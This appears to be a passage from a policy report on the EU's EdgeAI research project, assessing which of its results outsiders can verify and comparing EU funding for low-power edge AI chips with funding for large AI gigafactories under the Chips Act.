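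DINOv2 did best on every still-image test. It recognised 62.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 48.3% for the runner-up. But a method that fills in hidden parts of videos was much better at working out how a camera had turned, with 90.7% correct compared with 45.2% for DINOv2. Training with both methods gave 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.6% on camera rotation. The study matched the number of training updates, but the amount of computation per update varied between methods, although the abstract describes the computing budgets as matched.

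### A paper that EdgeAI can't claim

In the 2024 progress report on CORDIS, the partners say they investigated "Sparse Stream Semantic Registers" for spiking neural networks. An ordinary processor running such a network spends much of its time looking up the few weights it needs. The registers handle these lookups in hardware, which leaves the processor free for arithmetic.

Manoni, Scheffler and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpikeStream*. In their unoptimised program, only one of the eight instructions in the central loop did useful arithmetic. With the registers, a simulated chip ran the network 5.6 times as fast at the same precision. Four of the six authors work at the University of Bologna, an EdgeAI partner, but the acknowledgement credits Samsung and two other EU projects, Graph-Massivizer and DECICE. The work may be related to the EdgeAI partners' research, but the paper gives no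 basis for counting it as a result of the grant.

### Reports, theses, a book and events

CORDIS listed 14 public deliverables in April 2026. Seven are the requirements reports, including the cross-sector road map. The other seven are the project handbook, a risk plan, an initial standardisation plan, a publicity plan, a publicity report, a progress report on the first seven months, and a report on the website and social media. None covers the finished demonstrators or their test results. The partners may have written confidential technical reports.

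The list of publications on that page is incomplete, as it leaves out all six papers that acknowledge the grant. An automatic search of OpenAIRE, a European index of research, failed with an error. Busia and Vermesan instead direct readers to the project's collection on Zenodo.

Two doctoral students had defended their theses by the end of 2024, according to the report on CORDIS. It links them to the mobility work at EDI but doesn't give their names or thesis titles. It also lists contributions to *Advancing Edge Artificial Intelligence*, an open-access book from River Publishers, among the main achievements. The book is more informative about edge hardware than most of the papers because it includes Pinzari and colleagues' measurements of speed and energy use on small boards.

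The project also formed a cluster with ten other European projects, including TRISTAN, REBECCA and NEUROKIT2E, to exchange knowledge about chips, software tools and industrial uses. According to the progress report, the cluster should have a significant effect on the European edge AI community, but the report describes no joint technical result. Researchers in the field also meet at EEAI, an annual European conference on edge AI, with editions in Cagliari in 2024, Naples in 2025 and Malta in 2026.

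The progress report describes other work in only a line or two. The partners analysed ways to explain a model's decisions on small hardware and used generative AI to enlarge datasets. They also developed a secure way to transfer models between devices in federated learning, where devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The report gives no measurements of this work, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

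### What outsiders can verify

The table covers the six papers that acknowledge the grant. It leaves out national research agencies and providers of computing time.

| Paper | Date | Speed test on an edge device | Link to the code | Other projects credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | January 2024 | yes, at 8 bits | no | none |
| Norouzi and colleagues | June 2024 | no | yes | MODI |
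| Pijlman | June 2024 | no | no | none |
| Englert and colleagues | April 2025 | no | no | Ecomobility |
| He and colleagues | July 2025 | no | no | AIMS5.0 |
| Englert and Dubbelman | August 2026 | no | yes | Ecomobility |

The papers by Lu and colleagues and by Pijlman have the clearest connection to EdgeAI, since they credit no other project. The acknowledgements in the other four don't separate what each project paid for. EdgeAI can fairly say that it supported this research, but not that the results depended on its money.

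Two pieces of public code can be traced to the grant, one for merging tokens and one for the 2026 training study. Both come from papers with a second funder. Other researchers can use the code to repeat the experiments, although repeating the training study requires expensive GPUs. The timing-diagram team generated a large dataset, but its paper has no download link.

There is less evidence for the hardware. The progress report gives no product names or test results for the partners' radio nodes or their platform with several processors. The i.MX8M Plus served only as test equipment for the architecture search. The public list includes the initial plan for standards but no later report on its results.

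In November 2026, the newest summary on CORDIS covered 2024, and there was no public final report. No public progress report covers the last 18 of the project's 43 months, including the period when the partners should have finished and tested the demonstrators.

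## How does EdgeAI fit EU spending on low-power local AI and on large data centres?

The EU funds both AI on small devices and very large data centres, mostly through separate bodies. The Chips JU pays for edge projects such as EdgeAI. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU's supercomputing body, plans to buy computing time from up to seven "AI gigafactories". EdgeAI covers an early stage of the edge work, before prototype chips. The public money planned for gigafactories is about 20 times as much per year as the total for four edge efforts whose funding is known, but most of the gigafactory money depends on an EU budget that the member states haven't agreed yet.

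### The case for edge AI

EPoSS and INSIDE, two of the three industry associations that help run the Chips JU, argued for edge AI in a joint roadmap, *Artificial Intelligence at the Edge* (EPoSS, 2025). They justify research in the field largely as EdgeAI does, by citing fast response, privacy and limits on connectivity. Their members compete for Chips JU grants, so both associations have an interest in how that money is spent.

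How much these advantages matter depends on the application. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a short delay in communicating with a data centre matters for emergency braking, but not for a forecast of next month's electricity use. A camera that analyses its own video can keep the images private unless someone hacks it. The reduction in data traffic is the easiest advantage to show, as with EdgeAI's planned roadside units.

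The roadmap's argument about energy is much weaker. EPoSS and INSIDE imagine a service that answers questions on smartphones with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Each answer has 60 tokens (here, pieces of text) and must arrive within five seconds. To serve 5.16 billion "Gen Z" users, a figure more plausible for all smartphone users than for one generation, the cloud would need more than 40,000 computing clusters of up to 130 megawatts each. EPoSS and INSIDE conclude that serving generative AI from the cloud on a large scale is neither economically nor environmentally sustainable.

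Those clusters would draw up to 5,200 gigawatts, roughly one and a half times the world's average electricity output. The figure is this high because the calculation in effect assumes that everyone asks a question at the same moment and gets a whole GPU. Each cluster would use 130 megawatts to serve about 129,000 people, or about 1,000 watts per person, which is roughly what a data-centre GPU and its cooling need. In reality, one GPU can answer many people at once. If each person asked 50 questions a day, spread evenly, about 116 clusters would be enough, even if each GPU answered only one person at a time.

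The industrial argument is stronger. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) lists power electronics, microcontrollers, photonics and sensors among the EU's strengths in chips. These parts go into cars, factory machines and measuring devices. Infineon and NXP, which both make them, have worked on EdgeAI. Politicians also want the EU to depend less on foreign suppliers. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the EU relies on other countries for over 80% of key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

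### From research to prototype

EdgeAI is one of several public efforts on edge AI that cover different stages of development. dAIEDGE, a €10.7 million research network, is the closest to basic research. PREVAIL gives chip designers access to expensive manufacturing tools. It began in December 2022, the same month as EdgeAI. Four research institutes run it: CEA-Leti in France, Fraunhofer in Germany, imec in Belgium and VTT in Finland.

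According to The Next Web's *EU consortium for edge AI calls for design proposals* (2024), PREVAIL received €156 million from the European Commission and the institutes' home countries for 42 months, with about 80% of the budget going to tools. CEA's *PREVAIL* (2026) reports that the institutes have installed and qualified all 52 tools, which works out at about €2.4 million per tool. The tools handle 300-millimetre silicon wafers, a standard size in modern chip plants. They cover memory that keeps its contents without power, stacked chips, and radio and optical connections. Companies and universities can now request access through a website, and the institutes assess the risks and how long the work would take.

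The Chips JU then opened a call for the prototypes themselves. According to Ideal-ist's *DIGITAL-JU-CHIPS-2025-IA-LEAI*, it offered €20 million for about four projects on low-power edge AI chips and closed on 17 September 2025. The prototypes should reach technology readiness levels 6 to 7, which means testing in real-world conditions, and should use PREVAIL and other European pilot lines. On the usual timetable, the winners would have signed their grants by May 2026.

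EdgeAI-Trust, which runs from 2024 to 2027, overlaps most with EdgeAI. Its 49 participants, including the coordinator in Ingolstadt, are developing a common architecture that lets devices learn together, plus tools for building and checking such systems. They plan to apply it to automated vehicles, production and agriculture, according to CORDIS. EdgeAI-Trust has an EU grant for an "innovation action", which is closer to the market than a "research and innovation action" like EdgeAI. Both projects have participants in Reims, Cannes, Grenoble and Agrate Brianza, so some organisations may be continuing earlier work. Another edge AI project, NeAIxt, began in 2025.

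| Effort | Main purpose | Public money | Stage | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dAIEDGE | Research network | €10.7 million | Research | Began in 2023 |
| EdgeAI | Hardware, software and 20 demonstrators | About €21–24 million, partly estimated | Levels 4–5 | Planned work ended in June 2026 |
| EdgeAI-Trust | Architecture and tools for learning across devices | Listed by participant on CORDIS | Innovation action | Runs until 2027 |
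| PREVAIL | Shared tools for making chips | €156 million | Early prototypes | Open to users |
| 2025 chip call | Low-power AI chips | €20 million | Levels 6–7 | Closed to applicants |

In principle, a chip design could move from EdgeAI to PREVAIL and then to a project under the 2025 call. This route only suits chips, because an inspection system for circuit boards or a database of production knowledge would need a customer and a software company rather than a clean room.

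### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's large-scale programme has two tiers. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes the smaller tier as a set of hubs that use the EU's supercomputers to develop generative AI models for areas such as health, manufacturing and climate. There are 19 hubs, plus 13 "antennas", and they offer small firms free support.

The gigafactories would be much bigger. The call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

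Private investors would supply about €20 billion of the planned €30 billion for the EU's AI gigafactories. The EU and the states would contribute up to €10 billion by promising to buy computing time once the sites are running. The companies therefore have to pay for construction first, but some of their income is secured in advance. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that the participating states must buy at least as much as the EU.

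The EU has so far committed €1 billion under its budget to 2027, and another €4 billion depends on the next budget. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports limits on EU funding of €500 million per site under one option and €1 billion under the other. If these options correspond to the four medium and three large sites, the limits add up to exactly €5 billion.

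Bids for both parts of the call were originally due on 12 November 2026, but both deadlines have moved. On 5 November, the EuroHPC JU (2026) moved one to 4 February 2027 because some states had not finished the budget procedures for their own contributions. The other moved first to 3 December and then to 30 December to give bidders more time. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection, which would be the second half of 2028 if the winners are known in early 2027.

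### Comparing the public money

EdgeAI, PREVAIL, dAIEDGE and the 2025 chip call together account for about €210 million of public money for edge AI. The planned public funding for gigafactories is almost 50 times as much. Their first phase alone, with €1 billion from the EU and another €1 billion from national governments, is almost 10 times as much. This is a fairer comparison than EdgeAI's €35 million against the gigafactories' €30 billion, because those totals include private money and set a single project against a whole programme.

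The funding periods also differ. PREVAIL's funding averages about €45 million a year and EdgeAI's about €6 million. If dAIEDGE and the new chip projects last three years each, the four together average about €60 million a year. If the EU and the states spread their €10 billion evenly over 2027 to 2034, gigafactories would get €1.25 billion a year, about 20 times as much as the four combined.

This ratio is rough because it leaves out EdgeAI-Trust, NeAIxt and purely national programmes, and because the four edge efforts didn't all run at the same time. But even if the missing projects added another €100 million a year, the gigafactories would still get nearly eight times as much. Some of the difference reflects costs, since a single gigafactory needs €4–5 billion, while a useful edge experiment can run on a portable board. The money also buys different things, as gigafactory funding pays for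 computing time that researchers, companies and public bodies can use, possibly to train models for small devices.

### The Chips Act and its revision

The 2023 Chips Act was meant to help double the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) credits the Act with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment, and with new pilot lines and competence centres. But the EU's share has hardly moved. The Parliament's researchers put it at under 10%, and the news service Agence Europe at barely 10.5%. The European Court of Auditors concluded in its 2025 report on microchips that the EU was very unlikely to reach the target.

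On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0. The Parliament's briefing describes the first Act as focusing too much on building "gigafactories" (here, large chip plants) and too little on advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The proposal would support these areas and try to increase demand for European chips. The European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* says the proposal also aims to bring research results into industrial use faster. That could help projects like EdgeAI, whose results still need a buyer.

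The Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, and it has no budget yet. Pierre Chastanet, the Commission official responsible for microelectronics, said in June that "money will be scarcer" under the new Act, according to Science|Business. Funding for both chips and gigafactories depends on the negotiations over the EU budget from 2028, so the two approaches could compete for money even if the engineers working on them see no conflict.

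The market gives politicians a reason to look beyond Europe's current strengths. Analysts expect world chip sales to rise from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026, mainly because of demand for AI infrastructure and the fast memory it needs. A forecast that The Next Web cited in 2024 put the global edge AI market at about $63 billion in 2030. That is only about 4% of expected chip sales in 2026, although the two figures cover different things.

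### What still needs a data centre

The most capable AI models have far too many weights for a phone or a factory controller. Companies train them in data centres and mostly run them there too. EPoSS and INSIDE define edge AI as training models in the cloud and then putting them on devices, and they call cloud computing "essential" for training generative models. They also suggest training on a company's own premises to reduce dependence on the cloud.

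Smaller generative models now run on devices. In 2025, Apple described a model that runs on its phones. It has about 3 billion weights, compressed to 2 bits each, so they take up about 0.75 gigabytes. The 7-billion-weight model from the roadmap's example would need about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which many phones could hold.

Speed is a second limit. To produce each token, the processor normally has to read nearly all the weights from memory. If a phone's memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, a 3.5-gigabyte model can produce at most about 17 tokens per second. The roadmap's imaginary service needs only 12. A good phone might therefore be able to answer the question itself, which is a better argument for the edge than the 40,000 clusters. However, the phone would also need time to process the question, and heavy use could overheat it or drain the battery.

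EdgeAI's smallest devices, by contrast, cannot hold that model. A microcontroller with 1 megabyte of memory would need 3,500 times as much. It can still recognise a vibration or a movement, because a small specialised network is enough for that. A much more capable model in a data centre may add nothing for such tasks, so local AI and data centres often don't compete.

They do compete for tasks in between, such as answering a technician's questions about a machine. A company could run a small model on a local server, or pay for a better one in the cloud. The gigafactories would also offer inference, so some of this work could go to them. The local model could also handle routine questions and pass difficult ones to a data centre.

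### Energy savings depend on use

Local processing saves the energy needed to send data, but whether it saves energy overall depends on how long the device stays on, how often it does useful work and how much energy it took to make. At the 3 millijoules per image that Pinzari and colleagues measured on the Coral board, 10,000 images take 30 joules. A device that draws 1 watt while waiting uses the same amount in 30 seconds, so if it waits all day, the efficiency of the AI chip has little effect on its total energy use.

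A data centre can keep its chips busy by sharing them among many customers, while a chip in a machine may sit idle all night. Neuromorphic hardware can save energy during idle periods, but the rest of the device, including the radio and the sensor, still needs power.

The energy used in manufacture can matter even more. If making an extra AI module took 50 kilowatt-hours, a module that saved 1 watt around the clock would repay that energy in less than six years, but one that saved 1 watt for only an hour a day would need 137 years. Adding AI to a chip that the device needs anyway takes much less energy, and so does using the device for longer, which was one of EdgeAI's objectives. The project's public documents include no such calculation for its demonstrators, so the general claim that edge AI saves energy can't be assumed to apply to them.

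### Paying for the next stage

Once a system reaches EdgeAI's level 5, a manufacturer would still have to show that it works for years, meets safety rules and costs less than it saves. The 2025 chip call pays for part of this work, but its grants of €1–5 million will fund only about four projects, while EdgeAI alone planned 20 demonstrators.

Infineon and ams OSRAM planned their systems for their own production, so they could keep using a successful one without finding an outside customer. A small firm with a new sensor is in a harder position. PREVAIL can help it make a first sample, but the firm then needs investors, a production partner and orders. European funding for large data centres might make it cheaper to train the sensor's AI model, but it doesn't solve this problem.

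### Who would earn the money?

Even if edge AI succeeds in Europe, much of the income could go to American suppliers. Nvidia uses the same chip architecture, Ampere, in its A100 data-centre GPUs and in its Jetson Orin boards for devices, so a developer who already uses Nvidia's software in a data centre can easily stay with the company at the edge. EPoSS and INSIDE warn of Nvidia's growing dominance in the field. They also name Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth as the neuromorphic chips that have set the standard.

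Researchers with links to EdgeAI also used American hardware, such as the Coral and Jetson boards, although Lu and colleagues chose a processor from the Dutch company NXP. European designers can also build on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. The roadmap's example is PULP, a low-power platform that the University of Bologna develops with ETH Zurich.

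The gigafactories have the same problem on a larger scale. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the future sites obtain hardware. Large foreign cloud companies may also become main customers of a gigafactory, and the services they run there may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that these could be the same companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

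Europe depends less on foreign suppliers for the simplest edge devices than for AI data centres. According to Agence Europe, the EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the chips that AI data centres need, which are made with processes below 5 nanometres. Many microcontrollers and sensors are made with older processes, in which European companies are strong. European manufacturers can also benefit from imported chips, for example if the chips help a factory produce fewer faulty parts.

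### Where the two approaches meet

The Commission presented Chips Act 2.0 and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act in one package on technological sovereignty. The EPoSS-INSIDE roadmap assumes that industry will use both small devices and large data centres, and the Commission has not chosen between them. A carmaker could train a model in an AI gigafactory, shrink it with methods like those EdgeAI's partners studied, and run it on a European chip in the car.

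In the research behind EdgeAI, He and colleagues had already used data-centre GPUs to train a model that companies can run on their own computers. For such researchers, cheap access to an AI factory could be worth more than another small grant. But this access would not give them the microcontrollers, field tests and industrial partners that EdgeAI was meant to bring together.
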